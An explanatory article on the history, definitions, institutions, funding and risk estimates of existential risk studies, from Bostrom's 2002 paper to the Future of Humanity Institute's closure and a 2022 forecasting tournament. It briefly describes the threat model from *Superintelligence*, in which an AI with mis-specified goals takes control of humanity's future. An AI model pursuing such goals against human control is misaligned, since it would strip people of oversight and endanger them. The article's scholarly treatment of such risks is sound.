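# Existential risk studies: its history, institutions and critics

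## What is existential risk, and how did it become a field of study?

Existential risk studies is a small academic field that examines existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Scholars disagree about how to define such a loss. The field's subjects include asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, from which people might still recover. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, set the threshold at the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population, and treat existential risks as the extreme cases within this larger class. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that most definitions of global catastrophe include the Black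 Death. Humanity recovered from it, so it was not an existential catastrophe.

The literature on existential risk is young. Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents up to 2024 that use the phrase "existential risk" in Scopus, a database of academic publications, with a steep rise from about 2010. The count is rough because it omits the reports, forum posts and shared documents in which much of the discussion takes place.

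### How extinction became thinkable

People have told stories about the end of the world since the earliest writing. In nearly all of them someone survives, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or in the next cosmic cycle. Human extinction in the modern sense is final and has natural causes. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, give four reasons why almost nobody worried about it before the nineteenth century. Naturalists largely denied that any species could vanish until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that huge bones from Siberia and North America came from extinct animals, mammoths and mastodons. Most people also thought humans stood apart from nature, a belief that Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) undermined. Religion had long supplied the accepted account of humanity's fate, and lost its monopoly only slowly. Until the second half of the twentieth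 century, scientists agreed on no mechanism that could kill everyone, apart from the very slow running-down of the universe implied by the second law of thermodynamics.

The historian Thomas Moynihan argues in *X-Risk* (2020) that a religious apocalypse completes the moral order of the world, whereas extinction would leave a universe with nobody in it to find anything good or bad. He traces the idea to the Enlightenment, rather earlier than Beard and Torres do. Fiction writers took it up well before most scientists did. Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) follows the survivor of a worldwide plague, and Lord Byron reportedly wondered whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet.

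### The concerned scientists

Nuclear weapons first gave humans a plausible means of causing their own extinction. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned in a joint manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They feared that a minority would die quickly and that radioactive fallout would kill the rest slowly, through disease. One signatory, Hermann Muller, had won a Nobel Prize for discovering that radiation causes genetic mutations. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed arms control from 1957 onwards. Veterans of the Manhattan Project had already founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and it introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947.

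Others focused on the environment. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson named chemical contamination, alongside nuclear war, as a central problem of the age. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*. The report used the first computer models of the whole world system to project that growth would reach its limits within a century if trends continued.

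By the early 1980s some researchers thought that soot from burning cities would do more harm in a nuclear war than fallout. The soot would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight, and harvests would fail around the world, causing famine. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco named this "nuclear winter". The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled it in the journal *Science*, and Sagan described the findings in a mass-circulation magazine before the paper appeared. Geology made the idea more plausible. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez had proposed that dust from an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs in a similar way, contradicting a long-standing view that global catastrophes do not happen.

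Beard and Torres credit these scientists with establishing that human extinction was a real possibility, but find their theoretical tools too simple. The scientists would follow a single chain of causes from one trigger to disaster, and they paid less attention to why societies are vulnerable. Some also opposed measures such as civil defence, partly from a justified worry that these would not work.

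Three books then covered many dangers together. The philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) surveyed the science and ethics of extinction and gave the fullest defence of the "doomsday argument". Leslie asks readers to think of themselves as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose 100 billion people have been born so far. If the final total is 200 billion, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one half; if the total is 100 trillion, it is one in a thousand. Being born this early is therefore 500 times as likely under the smaller total, which is a reason to expect humanity to end sooner than one otherwise would. Most outsiders are sceptical of such reasoning.

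In *Our Final Century* (2003), the cosmologist Martin Rees put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at about 50%. Beard and Torres consider the figure of little scientific value, although it drew public and scholarly attention. Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a leading economic analyst of law, brought cost-benefit analysis to the subject in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004).

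### Bostrom's 2002 paper

Beard and Torres date the field proper from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), an article published between Leslie's book and Rees's. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was at Yale when the paper came out and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford three years later. The paper's first audience was transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, for example by living far longer or thinking far better. Bostrom presented a draft at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, and then announced it in May 2001 on the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group.

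The paper begins with a grid. A risk may be personal, local or global in scope, and either endurable or terminal in intensity. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide local and terminal, the thinning of the ozone layer global and endurable. Existential risks fill the remaining corner, global and terminal. They are risks that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorts them into four classes:

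- *Bangs* are sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that wipe out intelligent life. Bostrom ranked the candidates roughly by probability, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth.
- *Crunches* leave humans alive but permanently stop them from developing into "posthumans". Possible causes include exhausted resources, a world government that halts progress, and "dysgenic" pressures, meaning a decline in average intelligence because less gifted people have more children. Bostrom thought the last of these too slow to matter.
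- *Shrieks* are futures in which some form of posthumanity arrives, but only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. A repressive world regime could bring one about, or a single uploaded mind that shuts out everyone else.
- *Whimpers* are slow. A posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, over a long time, into something in which almost nothing of value remains.

Earlier writers had mostly considered one danger at a time. Bostrom grouped them together because people ordinarily manage hazards by learning from accidents, and an existential catastrophe would leave no one able to learn from it. He also counted a danger as real if people at the time could not rule it out. He therefore included the first atomic test, because some physicists had feared it might ignite the atmosphere, although later work showed this was impossible. He subjectively estimated the chance of an existential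 disaster to be at least 25%.

The other, more contentious novelty was to measure disaster by lost potential as well as by deaths. By this measure, Bostrom considers both world wars, the Black Death and AIDS "mere ripples", because none of them altered the long-term fate of the species. It also means that a humanity that lived on in peace but never developed advanced technology would have suffered an existential disaster.

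### *Astronomical Waste*

The best-known argument for giving lost potential so much weight is in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). It assumes total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, including that of people who might be created. Not all utilitarians accept this. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that utilitarians favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

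Bostrom first estimates how many lives the accessible universe could support. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Advanced technology might draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from the resources around each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated minds at any one time, or about 10³⁸ lives per century. Readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person can use a second estimate, with ten billion biological humans around each star, or 10²³ people in all. Even on this lower figure, humanity loses more than 10¹³ potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster.

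Bringing settlement forward by one second would apparently do more good than almost any charity, but Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters far more. Extinction would lose the whole future, whereas delay would lose only a tiny part of it, because galaxies last for billions of years. He writes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The paper does not include the arithmetic, but it can be reconstructed. Suppose p is the probability that settlement eventually happens, T the number of years for which the resources last, d the delay and v the value produced each year. The expected value, meaning the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, is p × v × (T − d). Raising p by 0.01 makes up for a delay of 0.01 × T ÷ (p + 0.01). If T is a billion years, that is at least 10 million years, and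 more if p starts out low. Since nobody can speed up or slow down technology by more than a few decades, reducing the risk is worth far more than any achievable gain in speed. Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian's priorities "one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

Bostrom used the title *Astronomical Waste* to refer to the cost of expanding late. According to the EA Forum's entry on the phrase, later writers usually use it to mean the cost of never expanding at all.

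Bostrom argues that his conclusion does not require total utilitarianism, only a view that adds up value across people and does not discount the future heavily, even if what it values is friendship or beauty. A "person-affecting" utilitarian, however, cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway, and sees no loss in lives that never begin. On this view, extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. Bostrom concedes that this loss is in the same range as those from world poverty or disease, so preventing it is no longer an overriding priority. The stakes become astronomical again if people now alive have even a 1% chance of living long enough to benefit from the settlement of the universe. But then speed matters as well as safety, because those people must not die of old age first. The conclusion that safety comes far ahead of everything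 else therefore depends on counting possible people.

### Maxipok and the 2013 paper

Bostrom had already condensed this thinking into a rule in the 2002 article, "maxipok", which is to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where okay means free of existential disaster. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb and acknowledged other moral aims. *Astronomical Waste* then gave a stronger argument for it: if even a small change in the chance of survival outweighs millions of years of delay, most other considerations become negligible.

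The step from "reduce existential risk" to maxipok requires a further premise, that either all okay outcomes are about equally good or people today have little power to choose among them. Beard and Torres describe a case that challenges this premise. Humanity spreads through the universe and reaches a stable, technologically advanced state, but the civilisation contains more suffering than happiness. This outcome appears to be okay by Bostrom's rule, yet some effective altruists call such outcomes s-risks and regard them as worse than extinction.

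In 2013 Bostrom restated his position in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He redefined an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. His new benchmark was "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity could die out before reaching it, stall short of it, reach it in a badly flawed form, or reach it and later be ruined.

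The paper also raised the stakes. Bostrom supposed that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of subjective life, and allowed only a 1% chance that this was right. Even so, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. (The inputs in fact multiply out to more than that, about 10³⁰ lives of a century each.)

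### Three definitions and a test case

Many in the field want a definition of existential catastrophe that covers more than extinction, and *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) shows why. In its example, a totalitarian regime rules the Earth for thousands of years with no possibility of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage was done when the regime took hold. Bostrom's definition counts the regime's takeover as an existential catastrophe because the loss is permanent. It is harder to apply if there remains a slight chance of escape, because if people do escape, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore count as an existential catastrophe any event that destroys "a large fraction of expected value". Ord later chose a plainer wording in *The Precipice* (2020), "the destruction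 of humanity's longterm potential".

A case from Cremer and Kemp shows the differences. Suppose humanity survives for a billion years in a stable and fair society but never makes any major technological progress. Has an existential catastrophe occurred?

Under Bostrom's definition it has. The 2002 paper lists "technological arrest" among the crunches, and the 2013 paper includes a permanent plateau.

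Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the answer depends on one's values and on what the prospects were beforehand. A total utilitarian can compare the number of lives. Over a billion years, ten billion people at a time, each living a century, makes 10¹⁷ lives, while the biological version of Bostrom's settled supercluster would hold about 10³⁰. Even if settlement had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening, giving it up would lose nearly all the expected value. Someone who puts fairness and stability first, and who sees little gain in ever larger numbers, could consider the same billion years a triumph. The definition also requires an "event". If the society took shape when a regime permanently banned research, the ban would be that event, but it is harder to identify one if people simply never invented very much. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would rather describe some omissions of this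 kind as a missed "eucatastrophe", their word for an event that greatly raises expected value.

Ord's definition can't be applied until "potential" is defined. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the options. If potential is the value of the best future still possible, the billion-year society has lost none of it so long as it could still change course. But a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow has lost none either, and the concept should surely cover that case. If potential also depends on how probable each future is, it becomes expected value, and Ord's definition becomes the one he and Cotton-Barratt had given earlier.

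The question of whose probabilities to use remains. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent while its subjects still hope it will end. If a catastrophe is any event that makes the future look much worse, then the subjects' discovery of the truth also counts as a catastrophe, even though the discovery itself changes nothing. Greaves prefers to judge an event by what it would bring about, given the evidence, rather than by what it would reveal.

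Of the three definitions, only Bostrom's settles the test case by itself, because it includes a view of what humanity is for. With the other two, users must supply that view themselves, which makes the definitions acceptable to more people but harder to apply. Cremer and Kemp object that all three tie the study of danger to a theory of value.

### Three waves

Beard and Torres, whose history first appeared in 2020, divide the field's development since 2002 into three waves. Transhumanism and total utilitarianism motivated the first wave, described above. Its members wanted the technologies that could transform humanity and saw that the same technologies could destroy it. They mostly borrowed the concerned scientists' method of tracing each danger from its cause, and added doomsday-type arguments.

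The second wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with given resources. It took shape around 2009, when Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members give a significant part of their income to effective charities. At first global poverty was the movement's main concern. Some members then reasoned that if most people who will ever live have not yet been born, the way to help the most people is to improve the far future. This is longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the main one.

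Effective altruists rank causes by how important, how tractable and how neglected they are, and this affected which risks the field studied. According to Beard and Torres, many in the movement chose to work on AI safety because so few others did and because extra effort seemed likely to help, not necessarily because they thought AI the most probable cause of disaster. The second wave brought in far more money and people than the first. Calculating expected values and expressing personal beliefs as numbers became common.

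Researchers in the third wave start from the systems in which a disaster would unfold. Many came from disaster studies, earth science or public policy, and they hold no single ethical view. A Cambridge group led by Shahar Avin proposed in 2018 that a global catastrophe needs three things: a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and a failure to prevent or limit it. In a nuclear winter, these would be the food supply, the circulation of soot through the atmosphere, and perhaps a lack of stored food. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, then at the University of Copenhagen, argued that a fairly small shock could end an already fragile civilisation. The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden and technological, to "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and overpopulation,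 which build up slowly and span several disciplines.

Beard and Torres warn against reading the waves as schools or stages. They do not claim that one wave replaced another, and they note that many scholars have moved between waves without greatly changing their minds. Rees, one of their own examples, was a concerned scientist before the first wave was under way and later co-wrote the 2018 Cambridge paper. Bostrom, another example, reappears in their account of the third wave with a scheme for classifying civilisation's vulnerabilities, though they think the scheme still concentrates on the hazards.

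The numbering of the waves has also caused some confusion. Sundaram and Mani, summarising the same history, put Bostrom's early work in the second wave. In the original history, the concerned scientists belong to the field's prehistory and the first wave begins with Bostrom's papers. Émile P. Torres, who co-wrote the original history while a researcher in the field, later became one of the field's harshest critics.

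## Which institutions built the field, who paid for them, and what became of them?

Much of the field's work in its first fifteen years was done in one Oxford office building. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, originally for three years, but it lasted nineteen. The seed money came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, then the largest donation in the university's history. The school that Martin endowed passed £1.3 million to FHI between 2006 and 2012. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, thinks Martin's role can hardly be overstated, because academic funders like a subject with prestige, a track record and a home discipline, and existential risk studies had none of these (Sandberg, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*).

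The early institute was small, with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and existential risk was only part of its work. The European Union paid for its first large project, on the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of drugs, implants or other technology to improve healthy people. Staff took on some research mainly for the funding. Their publications in about the first twenty months included 40 journal papers.

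In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risk, and Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an edited volume with chapters on asteroids, nuclear war, nanotechnology and other dangers. Sandberg regards the conference as a milestone in turning scattered researchers into an academic community. AI was one of several topics, and the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known theorists of the danger from superintelligent machines.

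Bostrom tried to shield staff from the usual demands of academic life. They did not have to teach, and over time felt less pressure to publish in journals. In return they accepted contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30% received an offer to stay on.

### How AI became the first concern

In 2009 Bostrom began a general book on existential risk. The chapter on AI grew until it displaced the rest, and he published it in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. The book argues that a machine far more intelligent than any human could gain control over humanity's future, and that even a slight error in how its makers specified its goals could then cause extinction. The makers would have to solve the problem of control before building the machine, because they might not get a second attempt.

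The institute changed along with the book. By about 2010 its researchers had come to think enhancement would matter less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophes. Bostrom hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at a conference in January 2011 where an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated.

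*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others had started the year before, gathered AI researchers and their critics in Puerto Rico. Thousands of researchers then signed an open letter backing work on making AI safe and beneficial. Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, and $1.8 million of the first round went to researchers at FHI. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for AI safety.

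Many AI practitioners still doubted that work on AI risk was scientific, so FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences. Jan Leike, who spent time at the institute, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output and became a standard method for large language models. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up a programme on AI governance, reasoning that a technical solution would be of little use if nobody adopted it. The programme became the institute's largest team.

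Technology money probably did not start the field's shift towards AI, at least at Oxford, where Bostrom's chapter and the two hires came several years before Musk's gift and the still larger grants that followed. Effective altruists also had their own reason for choosing AI, which was that others neglected it. But donors had a large influence on how far the shift went, because more new money was available for AI than for any other subject.

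### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy but had outgrown it, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. From 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising funds. Researchers left as their contracts ran out, and the AI governance team became an independent organisation in 2021. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

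In a closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Former staff have many stories that support this. They invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project there, was offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world and warn of a second wave. The university could not easily accept the grant, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the faculty meant to throttle the institute.

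Some of the same people also criticise the institute. Sandberg admits that it invested too little in university politics and made serious missteps with other parts of Oxford. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were petty, such as travelling without a risk assessment or leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges on a forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

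Nearly all of this testimony comes from one side. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and Oxford has not publicly given its reasons for the closure. Its statement mentions only a regular review of "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied the long-run future, belonged to the same faculty and outlasted Bostrom's institute. Ough describes it as less zany and "more academically legible", which suggests that the faculty could tolerate the subject when the work looked more like ordinary philosophy.

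In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list, in which he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Oxford suspended and investigated him, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom says the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

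The former AI governance team, now called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has done well outside the university. In 2025 it hosted its largest group of year-long visitors, and alumni of its programmes have gone on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Three other models

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also depends on a university, but has fitted in better. It began with a conversation between the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011. They recruited Martin Rees, and the three founded the centre in 2012. Its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015. The centre covers biological, environmental and nuclear risks as well as AI, and since 2023 has been part of a larger Cambridge institute for technology and the humanities.

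The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk now also teaches. Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, reports that about 30 students from 14 countries completed the first year of its master's degree in global risk and resilience in July 2026, and that a doctoral programme will open in autumn 2027. The University of Cambridge's advertisement *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* (2024) called the degree the world's first full-time postgraduate course in the subject. A degree gives a university a reason to keep a centre that donor funding alone does not. Even so, the centre's position has not always been secure. When its director left for Columbia University in 2024, its job notice, *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), initially offered a successor only one year. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war,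 took over in March 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* describes one result, a free textbook and open course on nuclear weapons that Amadae and colleagues launched in 2026.

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, both risk analysts, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 as an American think tank independent of any university. They wanted to study the risks together, since a measure against one can make another worse. The institute never had more than five core staff. Barrett left for the US Department of Homeland Security in late 2024, and in the institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) Baum wrote that he was the only one left and had considered disbanding it. He thought funders and colleagues preferred work on single risks, but took full responsibility for the institute's size. Feder reports that only a handful of centres anywhere address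 several existential risks at once, which supports Baum's first point.

The institute is still publishing. Baum (2026) lists on his personal page a series of articles on democracy and catastrophic risk, commentaries on AI, and an August 2026 report on how armed forces affect the risks.

The Future of Life Institute began by funding research and later became a campaigning organisation. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, more than thirty times the largest grant FHI received. In March 2023 it published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed. No major laboratory paused, but the letter brought the argument to far more people than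 any academic paper had.

The Future of Life Institute has continued in this direction. In December 2026 its front page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and lists recent projects including a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", a "Pro-Human Assembly" and an index that grades AI companies on safety. Biotechnology and nuclear weapons remain among the institute's official subjects, but AI dominates the page.

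Smaller organisations fill gaps between these institutions. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative provides university researchers with services that their own administrations provide slowly or not at all, which Oxford's researchers had lacked. ALLFED, a non-profit, works out how to feed people if a nuclear winter or another disaster ruins harvests worldwide. Student fellowships, such as the ten-week summer programme at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, bring newcomers into the field. More than 100 students have attended the Chicago programme since 2022.

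### Who paid

Until 2016 Bostrom's institute drew about 60% of its core funding from Martin's school, 20% from private donors and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted to know whether the whole industry's reliance on the same few catastrophe models was itself a danger. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, then gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times as much as Martin's school, Amlin and private donors had given in the institute's first decade. Because of the hiring freezes, the institute never spent a large part of it.

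Tallinn has been the field's other steady funder. He co-founded the Cambridge centre and pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. The fund had given the centre more than $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

For some months in 2022 the field seemed about to become much richer. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the FTX Future Fund in February. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to projects meant to improve the long-run future. In November the exchange collapsed, and it emerged that he had used customers' deposits to cover losses elsewhere. The fund's staff all resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud. The affair damaged the reputation of effective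 altruism and of the institutes close to it, including some that had received little or no money from FTX.

Some of the money came from conventional academic funders rather than technology fortunes. The European Research Council awarded FHI €2 million for work on decisions under deep uncertainty. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, committed £10 million over ten years to a centre on the future of intelligence, which the Cambridge researchers launched in 2016 with Oxford and other partners. But such funders have rarely made grants this large, and losing one or two private donors could still close much of the field.

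### How large the field is, and where

The field is small. Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents in Scopus that mention "existential risk" and 131 that mention "global catastrophic risk". In Web of Science, another database, they found 244 and 76. Authors in the United States and Britain produced 64.8% of the literature, and those in other European countries 38.8%. (The shares total more than 100%, presumably because papers with authors in several countries count more than once.) South America accounted for 3.4%, southern and south-eastern Asia 3.6% and Africa 1.1%.

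The field has very few institutions in Asia or Africa. Sundaram and Mani write that none there is explicitly devoted to these risks, but their appendix lists two: a graduate school of "human survivability" at Kyoto University and a Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity at Peking University. The think tank Riesgos Catastróficos Globales exists partly to bring Latin American perspectives into the field.

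The published research is more varied than the funding. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) grouped papers by how much their reference lists overlapped. AI was one of ten clusters, which also included climate change, pandemics and food security. In November 2026 a group of researchers published a ranked list of fifteen emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophe. In a summary, Cremades (2026), one of the group, counts five that centre on AI and six on climate change. The use of AI in nuclear weapons systems ranked first, followed by states that lack the capacity to govern.

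### Reach into government

British politicians took an interest early. At least eight people from Bostrom's institute spoke to the UK parliament at various times. In 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, a report several of them co-wrote on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. A government minister mentioned it favourably in a speech, and in the same year Prime Minister Boris Johnson quoted Ord's *The Precipice* at the UN General Assembly. Sandberg, who records most of these events, does not trace any particular law or budget to them.

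The United States went further with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires the federal government to assess such risks and account for them in its disaster planning. The act lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. Sundaram and Mani note that the reasons for choosing these are unclear. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published the first assessment in 2024.

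Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on future technologies in 2015, and Ord later advised the Secretary-General's office. The UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council then commissioned the review by Sundaram and Mani, which appeared in May 2025. It finds that governments still mostly deal with one hazard at a time and rarely plan for the worst cases.

Asteroids are the exception. In late 2024 astronomers estimated that one, 2024 YR4, had a more than 1% chance of hitting the Earth. An international warning network, set up on the recommendation of a UN committee, alerted governments and organised further observations. By April 2025 these had ruled out a collision. Astronomers and space agencies, who had rehearsed such cases for years, deserve most of the credit.

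Since then much of the policy work has concerned AI. The Future of Life Institute spent 18 months with the Federation of American Scientists, an older body with roots in nuclear arms control, studying how AI alters nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. The federation's *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) reports that the partners marked the final report with a gala for more than 200 people, and gave awards to US senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Cambridge's researchers have worked less publicly. Some have worked inside government agencies, and others have run role-playing exercises with military leaders to show them how easily they can make decisions that raise the risk of war.

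Baum has come to doubt this approach, including his own part in it. He argues that experts who take neutral advice straight to officials leave out ordinary citizens, and then have no public support to call on when the officials ignore them. He points to the mass movement for nuclear arms control in the 1980s, and to American climate campaigners, who he says fell short with a narrow insider strategy in the 2010s and succeeded after organising the public.

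## How large is the risk, and how much is it worth to reduce it?

The field's most quoted estimates come from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Ord puts the risk from AI with goals that conflict with human interests at 1 in 10, more than half of the total. He estimates the risk at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

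### Which figures rest on a record

Only the estimate of natural risk is based on a long record. Fossils show that the genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be roughly 10%, and it would be smaller at any higher rate. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the true rate is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century, which fits Ord's figure. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh repeats Baum's caution that early humans did not depend on global supply chains, so their survival is weak evidence of how a modern civilisation would cope with the same shocks.

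No comparable evidence exists for human-made dangers. Eighty years without a nuclear war is too short a period to reveal a small annual risk. Physical models help a little. In one, a nuclear war between Russia and the United States starves more than five billion people, which is still short of extinction, and a rival team predicts much less soot and a milder outcome.

Estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and AI rest almost entirely on judgement, which varies a great deal. Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", which is hard to reconcile with Ord's 1 in 30, even though his figure also covers collapse without recovery. Ord asked readers not to treat his numbers as "completely objective" and to take from them only the order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes this caveat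 but raises the concern that people will anchor on the numbers anyway. If Ord's estimate for AI is ten times too high, his headline figure falls from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 13. Cremer and Kemp doubt that such numbers should guide anyone.

In February 2024, Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* reviewed the four largest risks but gave no new numbers, because the old ones were rounded and none had changed much. Ord thought that climate risk had fallen and that nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace. The picture for pandemics was mixed, since scientists had produced COVID-19 vaccines within a year but governments spent little on preparing for the next outbreak. It was also mixed for AI, since governments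 had begun to act but the largest technology companies had begun to race each other. Ord was somewhat reassured that language models, unlike the game-playing systems of 2019, did not pursue goals of their own, but expected developers to build agents out of them, as they have since done.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether other informed people would give similar numbers. It recruited 89 experts on the risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting things like elections and commodity prices a year or two ahead.

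Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the set-up in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in a team of only experts or only superforecasters, again in a mixed team, and once more after seeing what other teams had written. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments and for accuracy, and held money back until 2024 and 2030 to reward correct short-run forecasts. Because a bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody, participants also predicted how the experts and the superforecasters would answer the long-run questions, and were paid if they were right. The figures below are the medians of participants' own forecasts. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

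| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
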